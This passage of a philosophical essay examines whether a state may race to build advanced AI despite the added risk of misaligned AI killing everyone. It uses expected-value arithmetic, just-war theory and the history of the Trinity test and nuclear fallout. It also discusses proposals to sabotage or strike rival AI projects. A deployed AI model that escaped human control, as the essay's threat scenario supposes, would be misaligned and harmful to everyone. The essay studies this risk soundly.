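A government should put the expected added risk into the formula, not the most likely figure. Suppose its advisers are 90 per cent confident that racing adds only 0.01 points of risk, and think there is a 10 per cent chance that it adds 3 points. The most likely figure is well below the limit of 0.04 points, but the expected added risk is 0.9 × 0.01 plus 0.1 × 3, or about 0.3 points, which is more than seven times the limit. Uncertainty is therefore no reason to use a lower figure, because a small chance that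 the pessimists are right can account for nearly all of the expected risk.

The gain in security is just as uncertain. If American racing makes China race harder, as critics of racing fear, the chance of Chinese dominance might fall by much less than 10 points. If it did not fall at all, the break-even risk would be zero, no matter how bad Chinese dominance would be.

This weakens the test. The advisers' 90 and 10 per cent are guesses, and changing one of them by a factor of ten can reverse the answer. Officials who want to race and their opponents could each choose numbers that support their own position, and neither side could prove the other wrong. Gregory Kavka, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear deterrence, proposed a rule for choosing without reliable probabilities.

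Jonas's own answer was a "heuristics of fear", by which people should deliberately imagine the worst that a technology could do and, when forecasts conflict, listen to the bad one over the good one. In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) traces this to Jonas's view that modern technology has outrun people's ability to predict its effects. Jonas also wrote that people predict disasters in order to prevent them, so it would be unfair to mock the people who made a prediction if things turned out well.

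Racing makes this advice hard to follow because there are two bad forecasts, one that misaligned AI kills everyone and one that a rival takes control permanently. A government that considers only the second is not being cautious, because it ignores the first.

### Who has to prove it?

Current evidence cannot show whether the added risk is above or below the limit. The answer may therefore depend on whether the racing state has to prove that the risk is below the limit or its critics have to prove that it is above.

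Häggström thinks AI developers should show convincingly that the risk is small before they release a system, and that current tests can't show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a system will meet, and users of the most advanced models have kept discovering new abilities for months after release. Developers also have to run a model to test it, which could be dangerous if the model were good at manipulating its testers.

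Aaronson challenges this in a 2023 post. He argues that nobody proved the printing press, electricity or the internet would be safe, and that those who want to take AI away should also have to say what gives them the right. He adds that precaution can do great harm. In his view, the activists who fought nuclear power in the 1970s and 1980s, certain that they were saving the world, made it so expensive that countries burned more fossil fuel and worsened climate change.

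These are fair warnings against assuming that holding back is always safe. But some of the people developing AI think there is a serious chance that it will kill everyone, and the makers of the printing press did not think that about their invention. Caution doesn't have to mean a ban. According to LSE's *Risky Business*, Read and colleagues, who think that genetically modified crops carry a "risk of ruin", argue that precaution can also lead to more research or to the choice of a different technology. A cautious government might spend more on alignment research, or adopt the chip controls and protection against theft that Amodei backs, instead of speeding up American AI.

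The better arguments put the burden of proof on the racing state, because it creates the added danger, could choose not to, and has evidence that bystanders lack. A state that expects to benefit from racing also has a reason to underestimate the risk, so its confidence is poor evidence that the risk is low.

A defender of racing can reply that the results of holding back may also be irreversible, if the rival's dominance is permanent. Critics should therefore account for the danger of holding back, but the racing state must still show that its own policy is safe enough. It would need to show that racing makes rival dominance less likely, and by roughly how much. It would also need people who do not stand to gain from the race to estimate the total risk it adds, with the pessimistic estimates included in the average.

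## Does just-war reasoning permit it?

A reliable estimate of the added risk would not settle whether a state may impose it, because an act can be wrong even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms. Just-war theory, which concerns when and how states may fight, sets further conditions. Racing to build AI is not war, since the racing state attacks nobody, but the state does endanger outsiders to protect itself. People have worked out when a state may do that most fully in the case of war, so the theory is a fair test of racing.

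Ned Dobos applies similar reasoning to preparing for war in *Ethics, Security, and the War-Machine* (2020). He argues that a state has to justify keeping armed forces at all, and that the possibility of one day needing to fight a just war isn't enough. Armies are dangerous even in peacetime, because they can stage coups or alarm a neighbour into arming itself. A state that builds AI for its security likewise creates dangers before any conflict begins.

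The philosopher Thomas Hurka lists the usual conditions for a just war in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*. A war needs a just cause, a legitimate authority, a right intention and a reasonable hope of success. It must also be a last resort, and its destructiveness must not be out of proportion to the good it will do. A war that violates any of these conditions is wrong, though some violations are worse than others.

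### Just cause

The most widely accepted just cause for war is an armed attack on one's own state or another. A rival's expected lead in AI is a shift in power that might make an attack possible later, and a war to stop such a shift is preventive. Seth Lazar's entry on war in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes preventive war from pre-emptive war, which a state fights because it expects an imminent attack.

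Hurka thinks that merely preventive war is wrong, even against a state that will probably use its weapons aggressively someday. He compares it to imprisoning a man for a crime he is likely to commit but hasn't committed. On this view, Israel's 1981 air raid on Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor was wrong. If a rival's expected advantage were a just cause, both sides could have a just cause at once. Chinese leaders could point to the American lead in AI as easily as Americans point to the danger of losing it.

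Defenders of racing can object that building AI is much less drastic than starting a war. Few people think a country needs a just cause to buy tanks, even with no enemy in sight. But stored tanks don't endanger people in distant countries. When a state's preparations might kill foreigners, the ethics of self-defence may be a better guide. *Necessity in Self-Defense and War* (Lazar 2012) gives four conditions on which philosophers generally agree. The defender must face an unjustified threat, there must be some reason to prefer the defender's interests to those of the person harmed, and the force must be both proportionate and necessary.

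Chinese AI development is an unjustified threat if China means to use it to dominate other countries, or if it recklessly endangers them. In the second case, American racing would be an unjustified threat too. The evidence about China's intentions is weak. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people and companies linked to the United States had almost entirely constructed the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has let Nvidia sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be odd if it believed its survival depended on staying ahead.

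States should normally wait until an attack is close, because until then they may find another way to stop it. The best reply for defenders of racing is that waiting would be pointless if a rival with superintelligence could win before anyone had time to respond. Lazar accepts that a state might, in principle, have to act long before an enemy strikes. In practice, he says, governments almost always overestimate what force will achieve and overlook its unintended consequences, as they did in Iraq in 2003. This warning applies strongly to racing, since losing control of AI would be an unintended consequence. A state might have a just cause if a hostile rival were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage, but not merely because a rival might gain one some day.

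### Necessity

A war must also be a last resort. Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) revived the theory, warned that if people took this literally "we can never reach lastness", because a government can always send another diplomatic note. Hurka therefore treats the condition as a comparison. A government should estimate the good and harm that war and each alternative would do, allowing for the chance that each fails, and should fight only if war comes out best.

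The American and Chinese governments have both rejected even a slower pace, so defenders of racing can only predict, as Aschenbrenner does, that an agreement would fail, not claim that one has.

That prediction may be right. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, who favour an agreement, accept that enforcement would have to be very strong and that few people have made concrete proposals for it. Rendall and colleagues add that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, so restrictions might only delay it. But governments could also cooperate without limiting development, such as by working together on safety techniques or on ways to check whether a developer has met agreed standards. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research might succeed even if other measures fail.

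An alternative can make racing unnecessary even if it works less well. In the earlier example, preventing worldwide Chinese dominance could justify up to 1 percentage point of added risk, so racing would pass if it added 0.8 points. Now suppose a verified agreement would add no risk and lower the chance of dominance by 6 points, compared with 10 for racing. Racing would gain only 4 points more than the agreement, which would justify only 0.4 points of added risk, so racing would fail if it added 0.8.

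A country could adopt the chip controls and protection against theft that Amodei backs, though Aschenbrenner and Cruz make racing and submitting look like the only options. If they were, last resort would become a question of proportionality, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to War* point out.

### Proportionality

When Hurka weighs a war's effects, he counts almost every kind of harm, but only those benefits that belong to the war's just aims. Ending a recession, as the Second World War did, could not help to justify the killing. By the same rule, a state racing to build AI could not use earlier medical cures or faster growth to offset a risk that it imposes for its security. Lazar doubts that this rule holds in principle, since economic progress saves lives too.

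A just cause does not justify every risk. Hurka writes that NATO had a just cause for war when the Soviet Union invaded Czechoslovakia in 1968, but that most people think defending the country by force would have been horribly wrong because it could have started a global nuclear war. Unlike the invasion of Czechoslovakia, the one a racing state fears may never happen.

The Oxford philosopher Jeff McMahan reaches a similar conclusion about a current war in *Just War Theory and the Russia-Ukraine War* (2024). He regards Ukraine's defence as a clear case of a just war, but thinks a large enough danger to the rest of the world, from nuclear escalation or from famine if grain shipments stopped, could make it disproportionate. He also thinks NATO should not intervene directly, because Russia might respond with nuclear weapons. An aggressor who threatens something terrible enough can therefore make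 it wrong to resist him. This seems unfair to his victims, but the people who would die in a nuclear war have a claim as well.

McMahan treats risks that Ukrainians take for themselves differently. He thinks they have the right to decide whether to endure more war or accept Russian rule. The same reasoning might allow them to use cluster munitions. These can leave unexploded bomblets that kill civilians years later, but the land war is being fought in Ukraine, so Ukrainians would live with the danger. Americans could claim a similar right over their own lives, but not over the lives of Kenyans.

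Hurka allows governments some preference for their own citizens even in war, but less when they kill foreigners than when they choose whom to rescue. On this view, the ten-to-one preference for Americans in the earlier table could be used only if an even greater preference were acceptable in rescues. Hurka was writing about enemy civilians and left aside how much the lives of neutral people should count. It would be strange if they counted for less than enemy civilians' lives, since neutral people have even less to do with the conflict.

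In *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka also considers whether people may kill to protect political freedom alone. The philosopher David Rodin doubts that they may, since an invader might take over without bloodshed if nobody resisted. Hurka replies that an invasion threatens millions of people at once and violates their national home as well as their right to govern themselves. But he also relies on the fact that a defensive war kills mostly soldiers, whose deaths count for less if they chose to enlist. A misaligned AI would kill people who had made no such choice. A state may therefore have good reason to fight an invader for its independence but still lack a good enough reason to risk killing everyone.

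A racing state might blame its rival for part of the danger. If American racing led China to cut safety measures, that would be China's choice. Hurka finds it very hard to say how far another person's wrongful choice reduces one's own responsibility. If it removed all responsibility, NATO could have started a nuclear war over Czechoslovakia and blamed Moscow, which he finds very hard to accept. The United States might reasonably discount the risk created by China's haste, but that discount would not apply to the risk that an American system escapes American control.

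### Right authority

Just-war theorists have traditionally held that only a proper authority, usually a state, may go to war. Lazar argues that a government ought to have its people's authorisation, because it uses their resources, fights in their name and exposes them to danger. Congress could satisfy this condition by voting to race. The condition has never required a country to ask neutral states for permission before it defends itself.

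But the authority that citizens give to their government may have limits. Hurka describes a view on which a state's right to use force comes from the rights of its citizens, so the state is bound by the same limits as they are. If one American may not expose a family in Nairobi to a 2 per cent chance of death for his own safety, he can't give his government permission to do it for him. It also doesn't clearly help that millions of Americans want the same thing. Hurka thinks people may use somewhat more force when an attacker threatens many of them, but the family in Nairobi is not attacking anyone.

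Some theorists, including the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, reject legitimate authority as a separate requirement. Steinhoff also rejects last resort as one, while Pattison (2023), in *In Defence of Jus Ad Bellum Criteria*, wants to keep both for the imperfect world in which states actually fight. If Steinhoff is right, Kenyans' lack of a say in the decision is not a separate objection under just-war theory, though the harm they might suffer still counts.

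### A side effect, not an aim

A state racing to build AI does not want it to kill anyone, so the state's defenders can appeal to the doctrine of double effect, which says it is worse to intend harm, as an end or as a means, than to foresee it as a side effect. This is why many just-war theorists allow a pilot to bomb an arms factory knowing that a few people nearby will die, but forbid him to bomb their homes to frighten the enemy.

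Some critics reject the doctrine even as a defence of ordinary bombing. Trumbull (2023), in *Proportionality, Double Effects, and the Innocent Bystander Problem in War*, argues that it can't justify attacks that will foreseeably harm innocent civilians, because people keep their right to life unless they do something to forfeit it. His argument is about harm that an attacker expects, whereas racing creates only a chance of harm, so the argument does not directly rule out racing.

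Even if the doctrine is sound, it gives racing only limited support. The pilot must still choose the least harmful way to destroy the factory, and the deaths must be proportionate to what he achieves. According to McMahan, the dominant view in the just-war tradition also requires soldiers, up to a point, to accept a greater risk themselves rather than impose a smaller one on civilians. Theorists disagree about where that point lies, but a state that applied the rule to AI would have to accept some danger of falling behind to make bystanders safer.

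A racing state could take some precautions without slowing down much, such as guarding its models against theft or letting foreign institutes test them. The most obvious way to reduce the risk is to slow down when tests find something dangerous, and a state that refuses because of its rival puts others at risk to avoid a risk to itself. The doctrine of double effect is a defense against the charge that the state intends to harm people, but not against the charge that it does too little to protect them.

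### Supreme emergency

Defenders of racing may say that the danger is too great for ordinary rules. Walzer accepted a narrow exception of this kind, which he called a supreme emergency. His example was Britain in 1940 and 1941, when Nazi Germany controlled most of western Europe and Britain could strike back only with bombers, which could rarely hit anything smaller than a city. Walzer thought Britain was justified in deliberately bombing German cities because a Nazi victory was close and would have been a massive evil. He thought this justification ended once Britain had powerful allies and other ways to fight, although Britain kept bombing cities until 1945. He also did not think the exception covered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, even if, as President Truman argued, the bombs saved many thousands of lives.

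Critics fear that any threatened state could claim the exception. In *Supreme emergencies and the protection of non-combatants in war*, Bellamy notes that the Hutu and Bosnian Serb perpetrators of massacres in the 1990s insisted they were protecting their nations' security. A supporter of Walzer can answer that their claims were false, and that people abuse every rule. That answer is fair if others can check the claim, but it is weaker for a state in an AI race, which would judge its own danger partly from secret intelligence.

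Racing today would not meet Walzer's conditions, which require the danger to be both extremely grave and close. Chinese dominance might be as grave as a Nazi victory if it were worldwide and permanent, but it isn't as close as the danger was in 1940, when German troops were across the Channel.

Even if the danger were as close, the exception wouldn't fit easily. British bombing killed many Germans, but it did not put the survival of Britain, Germany or any other country at risk. Walzer allowed the exception because some evils threaten the survival of a whole people, and a misaligned AI could destroy every people, including the one the racing state meant to save. A defender might reasonably use the exception to excuse a tiny added risk taken to stop an imminent and permanent tyranny. But if the added risk were several percentage points, other countries' fear of human extinction would give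 them at least as good a claim to a supreme emergency as the racing state has.

### May other states resist?

If a racing state wrongs bystanders by endangering them, they may have a just cause to resist. Hurka's objection to preventive war is weaker here because a state running dangerous AI systems exposes people to harm now, whereas the reactor at Osirak might have helped Iraq make a bomb that it might later have used. Similarly, a passenger may take a drunk driver's keys before he hits anyone. But everyone knows drunk driving is dangerous, while governments disagree about AI, so bystanders would need good evidence that the risk was serious.

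Economic pressure is the easiest kind of resistance to justify. The Netherlands, for example, could restrict exports of ASML's machines, which chipmakers need to produce the most advanced chips. Sanctions would hurt the racing state's civilians, but McMahan argues that Russian civilians may be liable to the fairly minor harms of sanctions because they bear some responsibility for their leaders and have mostly failed to oppose the war. Voters in a democracy, who can object without risking prison, might be at least as responsible. McMahan is more doubtful that sanctions work, and those on Russia may even have increased support for its government.

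Sabotage is riskier. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), summarised by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang propose a system they call mutually assured AI malfunction. Each major power would threaten to disable any rival project aimed at superintelligence, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack and, as a last resort, by physical attack. If every government believed the threat, none would try to build superintelligence.

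Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see serious problems with this plan. AI companies may become so good at protecting their systems that sabotage no longer works, which would leave only missile strikes. A government might then bomb a data centre because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous system there, and so start a nuclear war. The threat, like agreed restrictions, might also do no more than buy time. They don't reject the plan outright, because racing could lead to nuclear war too and they can't say which danger is greater.

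Other writers would put the use of force under a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty that provides for "Protective Actions" against states that try to build superintelligence. These actions can include narrowly targeted airstrikes, but only after all diplomacy has failed. The drafters say that force should stop once it has removed the threat, and they think that spelling out when force is acceptable may help prevent governments from misusing it.

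*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that the United States could make preventive war less likely by persuading its adversaries that it would not trample them, even if it had AI that made this easy. This might ease Beijing's fears about American intentions, but it would do little for a bystander that mainly fears misalignment, because an American promise would not bind an AI that Americans could no longer control.

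Force against a nuclear power would have to pass the same proportionality test as racing. Suppose a strike on a data centre removed 1 percentage point of extinction risk but carried a 10 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war that killed a billion people. On average, it would save 82 million lives and kill 100 million people. If it removed 2 points, it would save 164 million, but the harm the attackers caused should still count for more than the harm they prevented, as Hurka argues. The strike would also have to be a last resort, and few bystanders have yet tried serious economic pressure. A state that bombed an American data centre on its own judgement would put people in Nairobi at risk of nuclear war, and they would have no more say in that decision than in the decision to race.

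## What do the first nuclear test and the fallout dispute show?

Governments have put people in other countries at risk for their own security before. In July 1945 the United States exploded the first atomic bomb, three years after some of its physicists had asked whether such an explosion could set the atmosphere on fire. This turned out to be impossible. Over the next 35 years the nuclear powers tested hundreds of bombs in the open air and spread radioactive dust, or fallout, around the world. The fallout harmed people, though the danger to any one person far from the test sites was small.

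### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as those of plutonium. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, but only at very high temperatures. A small group of physicists met at Berkeley, California, in the summer of 1942 to discuss the bomb, and Edward Teller asked whether its heat might make the nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough heat to cause more, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists also worried about nitrogen fusing with the hydrogen in water vapour, according to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024).

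J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, took the question seriously enough to travel to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton. The science writer Philip Ball, in Nautilus, dates the visit to 1943, but Wiescher and Langanke date it to 1942, as did Hans Bethe, who was at the Berkeley meeting.

In *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe told the science journalist John Horgan that he found the reaction "incredibly unlikely" and soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not completely rule out igniting the atmosphere. Emil Konopinski continued the calculations at Los Alamos.

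By July 1945 the idea that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere had become a joke. Shortly before the Trinity test in New Mexico, the physicist Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether it would happen. James Conant, the president of Harvard, who helped to oversee the project, watched the test. The flash lasted so much longer than he expected that he thought for a moment the atmosphere had ignited, as the historian Alex Wellerstein recounts on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog.

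### What the physicists calculated

Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602). The report is dated August 1946, 13 months after Trinity, although Häggström and others describe it as the study that preceded the test. Wellerstein thinks the wartime reasoning was probably similar, though he isn't sure it was the same.

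The three physicists compared how fast hot air would gain energy from fusion with how fast it would lose energy. In very hot air, electrons give off X-rays, which escape because the surrounding air is transparent to them. If the air loses energy faster than it gains it, the reaction dies out.

Where the physicists lacked data, they assumed the worst case, in which nitrogen nuclei fused about as often as their size allowed and every fusion released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most that any of the likely reactions could produce. They then divided the rate of energy loss by the rate of energy gain and called the result the "safety factor". As long as it stayed above 1, the air could not keep burning.

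The safety margin stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air got hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6. The report's summary, reproduced in Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?*, calls this the "only disquieting feature". However, that minimum applies at more than 100 billion degrees, and nuclear explosions heat the air to only a few million.

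The physicists estimated that heating a large enough ball of air to the dangerous temperature would require completely fissioning about 1.5 million kilograms of material. At most 1 per cent of a bomb's energy would be available for this, so a real bomb would need far more material. The Trinity bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Even with an impossibly large bomb, X-rays would pick up extra energy from the hot electrons on their way out and cool the air further.

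The report's conclusion nevertheless does not quite rule out some more complicated kind of burning. It adds that even a reaction that stopped within a few hundred metres might contaminate the atmosphere disastrously. It calls further work "highly desirable" because the argument is complex and has no satisfactory experiments behind it.

In the early 1950s, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure how readily nitrogen and oxygen nuclei fuse. For security reasons, officials did not tell the young physicists who ran the experiments why they wanted the data. The measurements showed that fusion was less likely than Teller and his colleagues had assumed. In 1979, Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood of the Lawrence Livermore laboratory ruled out a runaway reaction in the Earth's air or oceans under any circumstances. Wellerstein reports that, by their calculation, igniting the sea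 would take a bomb of 20 million megatons and twenty times as much heavy hydrogen as the sea contains. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) The largest bomb ever exploded released 50 megatons.

### Compton's limit

The problem first became widely known in 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck wrote about an interview with Compton. According to Ball, she reported that Compton would go ahead only if the chance of the bomb vaporising the world was below three in a million, and that the calculated chance was just under that. Horgan gives the limit as one in three million, which is nine times stricter. Compton also told Buck it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

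Bethe called this a complete misunderstanding. "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible," he wrote in the 1970s. Ball questions how much of the interview took place, because many of Buck's quotations closely match *Atomic Quest*, Compton's 1956 memoir. The comparison with Nazi rule is in the memoir, so it is Compton's own view, but Buck seems to be the only source for the figure. Compton's condition in the memoir was stricter. He wrote that the bomb must never be made unless the physicists firmly concluded that it could not explode the air or the sea.

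Bethe was right about the physics, but less clearly right about what people knew at the time. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee only that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". In October 1945 Teller wrote to Fermi that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because in July they had been extrapolating further from known facts. Wellerstein suspects that Teller exaggerated the earlier doubt to make the hydrogen bomb look safer.

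A calculation can also be wrong. The philosopher Toby Ord and two colleagues, in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), explain that when an expert calculates a tiny risk, the larger danger is often a mistake in the calculation itself. The overall risk has two parts:

risk = (chance the calculation is sound × risk it gives) + (chance it is flawed × risk if it is flawed)

Suppose the physicists' argument that ignition was impossible had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious error, and that such an error would mean a 1 in 100 chance of ignition. The risk would be 10 in a million, more than three times Compton's supposed limit. The physicists could reply that their margin was enormous at any temperature a bomb could reach, so only a very strange error would matter. That reply is persuasive, but it relies on a judgement about their own reliability that did not come from the report's equations.

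If the figure is real, Compton was far more cautious than the expected-value test requires. Suppose the bomb lowered the chance of a Nazi victory by 10 percentage points. On that test, a limit of three in a million would make sense only if Nazi rule was about one 33,000th as bad as the end of humanity. Few people who faced Nazi rule would have thought it so mild by comparison. Compton was probably thinking of all the generations who would never live, or he wasn't comparing expected values at all.

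The reason for taking the risk also changed before the test. The American project began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first, but Germany had mostly given up trying by 1942, according to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. Although American leaders did not know that for some time, they knew that Germany had surrendered in May 1945, two months before Trinity. Japan was still fighting, but it had no prospect of dominating the world. So when the United States carried out the test, it no longer faced Compton's choice between Nazi slavery and the end of mankind.

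### Who was told

Compton, Conant and the senior physicists knew about the question. Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon analyst, found no evidence that the scientists ever raised it with the civilian authorities, according to a reader's comment on Wellerstein's blog that summarises Ellsberg's book *The Doomsday Machine*.

Adolf Hitler did hear about it. In 1942 his armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction was certain to stop, and got no clear answer. Speer recalled that Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought that the Earth might become a glowing star under his rule, although he sometimes joked about it. Ball says Germany abandoned the bomb because its scientists doubted they could finish one in time to affect the war, not because of this fear.

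In early 1946, before the United States tested a bomb under water, the Nobel Prize-winning physicist Percy Bridgman wrote to Bethe to protest against "running even the slightest risk of such a colossal catastrophe". Bridgman admitted he was no expert in nuclear physics and did not really expect the world to end. He feared the public would later learn how flimsy the safety argument had been and turn against science. Los Alamos forwarded his letter to General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, but Wellerstein could not tell whether the letter changed anything.

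### Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Its designers expected it to release six megatons, but it released 15, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists notes in its reprint of Bethe's *The Hydrogen Bomb* (1950). They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up much of the fuel, would contribute almost nothing, but it produced extra fusion fuel under the bomb's intense radiation. Some of the best physicists in the world had left a reaction out of their calculation, which is the kind of mistake that matters in Ord's formula.

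Fallout landed on inhabited atolls, including Rongelap, where people waited about two days for the US Navy to evacuate them. Many suffered burns, sickness and hair loss. The fallout also covered a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, whose radio operator died that September. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a critical account from the time, reported that the explosion had poisoned several hundred people and that instruments in London had picked up its sound waves.

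The United States administered the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations, so the islanders could complain to the UN directly. In April 1954 more than 100 of them petitioned its Trusteeship Council for an immediate end to the tests. If the tests were absolutely necessary for the well-being of everyone in the world, the petition said, the Americans should at least move people to safety first, teach them how to protect themselves and pay for what they lost. The petitioners were open to a version of the cosmopolitan argument, but they wanted proof of necessity and protection. The Council recommended precautions and let the tests continue.

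In the same month Jawaharlal Nehru, the prime minister of India, proposed a "standstill agreement", under which the powers would stop test explosions even if they could not yet agree to disarm. India had no nuclear weapons and no part in the arms race, so it was a bystander state in this dispute. The proposal had no immediate effect, though the three powers then testing, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, suspended their tests between 1958 and 1961.

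### Teller's defence and the reply to it

Teller became the best-known defender of testing. In *Life* magazine in February 1958, he and the physicist Albert Latter argued that worldwide fallout was about as dangerous as being an ounce overweight or smoking one cigarette every two months. He returned to the subject in "The Fallout Scare", a chapter of *The Legacy of Hiroshima* (Teller and Brown, 1962).

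He weighed this tiny risk against a large gain in security. He argued that further tests would produce smaller battlefield weapons and "cleaner" ones with less fallout, and that if the United States stopped, the Soviet Union might go on testing in secret and pull ahead. Willard Libby, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, made much the same argument in a 1957 open letter to the humanitarian doctor Albert Schweitzer. Libby asked whether people would rather accept a very small risk from fallout or risk the annihilation that might follow if America gave up the weapons it needed to survive.

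Teller had good grounds for calling the individual risk small. At its peak in 1963, fallout gave the average person about 5 per cent as much radiation as natural sources such as rocks and cosmic rays. People accept bigger increases in radiation when they move from the coast to the mountains.

But a small risk to each person can kill many people. In their 1958 book *Our Nuclear Future*, Teller and Latter estimated that worldwide fallout would shorten the average life by one or two days. The world then had nearly 3 billion people, so humanity would lose about 8 million to 16 million years of life in total. If each victim lost 20 years, roughly 400,000 to 800,000 people would die.

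Linus Pauling, an American chemist and Nobel laureate, campaigned on this point. He drafted a petition against testing in 1957, and in January 1958 he gave the UN the signatures of more than 9,000 scientists from over 40 countries. That year he also joined Bertrand Russell and others in a lawsuit to stop the US government from testing. The courts dismissed it, partly because fallout did not threaten the plaintiffs differently from everybody else. By that reasoning, someone could sue a neighbour who poisoned his well, but no one could sue a government that put a little poison in every well in the world.

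Andrei Sakharov, who had helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, made the same objection. In 1958 he estimated that each megaton exploded in the atmosphere would eventually cause about 10,000 deaths and serious illnesses. Carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon that stays in the environment for thousands of years, would cause most of them, so most of the victims had not yet been born. His estimate was high partly because he assumed a much larger future population.

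Defenders of testing also compared fallout with everyday risks, saying that cars killed people too. Sakharov replied that cars made people's lives better, and that a careless driver could go to prison. Nobody would ever punish the people who ordered a nuclear test, because no doctor could show that a particular cancer came from it. Teller's comparison with cigarettes has a similar weakness. Smokers choose to smoke and get some pleasure from it, while a farmer in Peru had not chosen to breathe fallout from Bikini and got no such benefit.

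### How many people did fallout kill?

Modern estimates vary widely. In 1991, International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War estimated that atmospheric tests would cause 430,000 cancer deaths by 2000 and about 2.4 million in the long run. The first figure is roughly one death for every 7,000 people alive in 1960. In 2005, US government scientists estimated that global fallout could cause about 11,000 cancer deaths among Americans alive between 1951 and 2000.

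The economist Keith Meyers reached a much higher figure for the United States in a 2017 working paper. He compared death rates in counties with different amounts of fallout in their milk supply, and attributed between 340,000 and 460,000 deaths to the Nevada tests. This method can detect deaths from causes other than cancer, but it can also wrongly attribute the effects of something else to fallout.

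The other figures rely on the assumption that cancer risk is proportional to the dose, even at very low doses. Teller doubted this, and scientists still can't test it directly, because such small effects can't be distinguished among millions of ordinary cancers. The UN's scientific committee on radiation advises against multiplying very small doses by large populations to predict deaths. The true number might therefore be much lower than 430,000, but Teller could not know that it was. Even if he had thought the assumption had only a one-in-ten chance of being right, he should have expected about 43,000 deaths by 2000.

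### How the testing ended

In April 1962 Pauling joined a protest outside the White House against the resumption of atmospheric tests. He then went inside to President Kennedy's dinner for Nobel laureates, as *Out of the Nuclear Shadow* (2015) recounts. In August 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for his part in bringing it about.

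The treaty allowed underground tests as long as radioactive debris stayed inside the testing country's borders. Teller told the US Senate that ratifying it would give away the country's future safety, but senators approved it by 80 votes to 19. The United States carried out more tests after the treaty than before it, almost all of them underground, and did not fall behind the Soviet Union. Teller may have been right that security required testing, but it did not require testing in the open air, where the fallout reached everyone else. The arms race continued, and people still lived under nuclear threat.

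France and China did not sign the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere. France tested bombs over Moruroa, in French Polynesia, and in May 1973 Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice. France maintained that its fallout was harmless. Australia argued that fallout on its territory without its consent violated its sovereignty, whatever the dose, and that Australians had the right to decide whether to be exposed to it. In June 1973 the Court ordered France, by eight votes to six, to avoid tests that dropped fallout on Australia while the case went on, and it made a similar order for New Zealand. France denied that the Court had authority over the matter, refused to appear and carried on testing that summer. New Zealand sent a frigate to the test area with a cabinet minister on board.

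In 1974 France announced that it would move its tests underground. That December the judges decided, by nine votes to six, that the dispute no longer existed, so they never ruled on whether a state may spread fallout over other countries. Australia and New Zealand got most of what they wanted, but neither established the right it had claimed. The episode shows that states far weaker than a nuclear power can still make it face consequences for endangering them.

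### What carries over to AI

Anyone who defends racing to build AI on the grounds that it adds only a small risk has to answer the objection that Pauling and Sakharov raised against Teller. Officials are also likely to claim that security requires racing, and the 1963 treaty is a good reason to ask whether they could get that security another way. Protecting models from theft, for instance, may be a substitute for racing, as underground testing was for atmospheric testing after 1963.

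Fallout differed from a loss of control over AI in two ways. It harmed people gradually, so governments still had time to stop. It was also easy to detect because filters on aircraft could pick up debris from an explosion thousands of miles away, whereas a dangerous training run releases nothing an aircraft could collect. Each government could therefore check that the others were keeping the 1963 treaty.

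The comparison with Trinity is more contentious. A 2026 LessWrong post, *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment*, objects to a Trinity comparison in the debate over slowing AI, on the grounds that calculations at Los Alamos had ruled out Teller's idea that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere before anyone exploded one. This is mostly right, but it makes the comparison less favorable to AI developers, because they have no equivalent calculations to rule out catastrophe.

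Konopinski, Marvin and Teller knew the laws that govern how hot air gains and loses energy. They made the most dangerous assumption wherever they were unsure and still found that the air would cool, so they did not need to know the probability of ignition. Nobody can do this for AI, because no known law limits a future system's goals or abilities, and the most dangerous assumptions about them lead to catastrophe. Judging a superintelligence safe would therefore require a reason to reject those assumptions.

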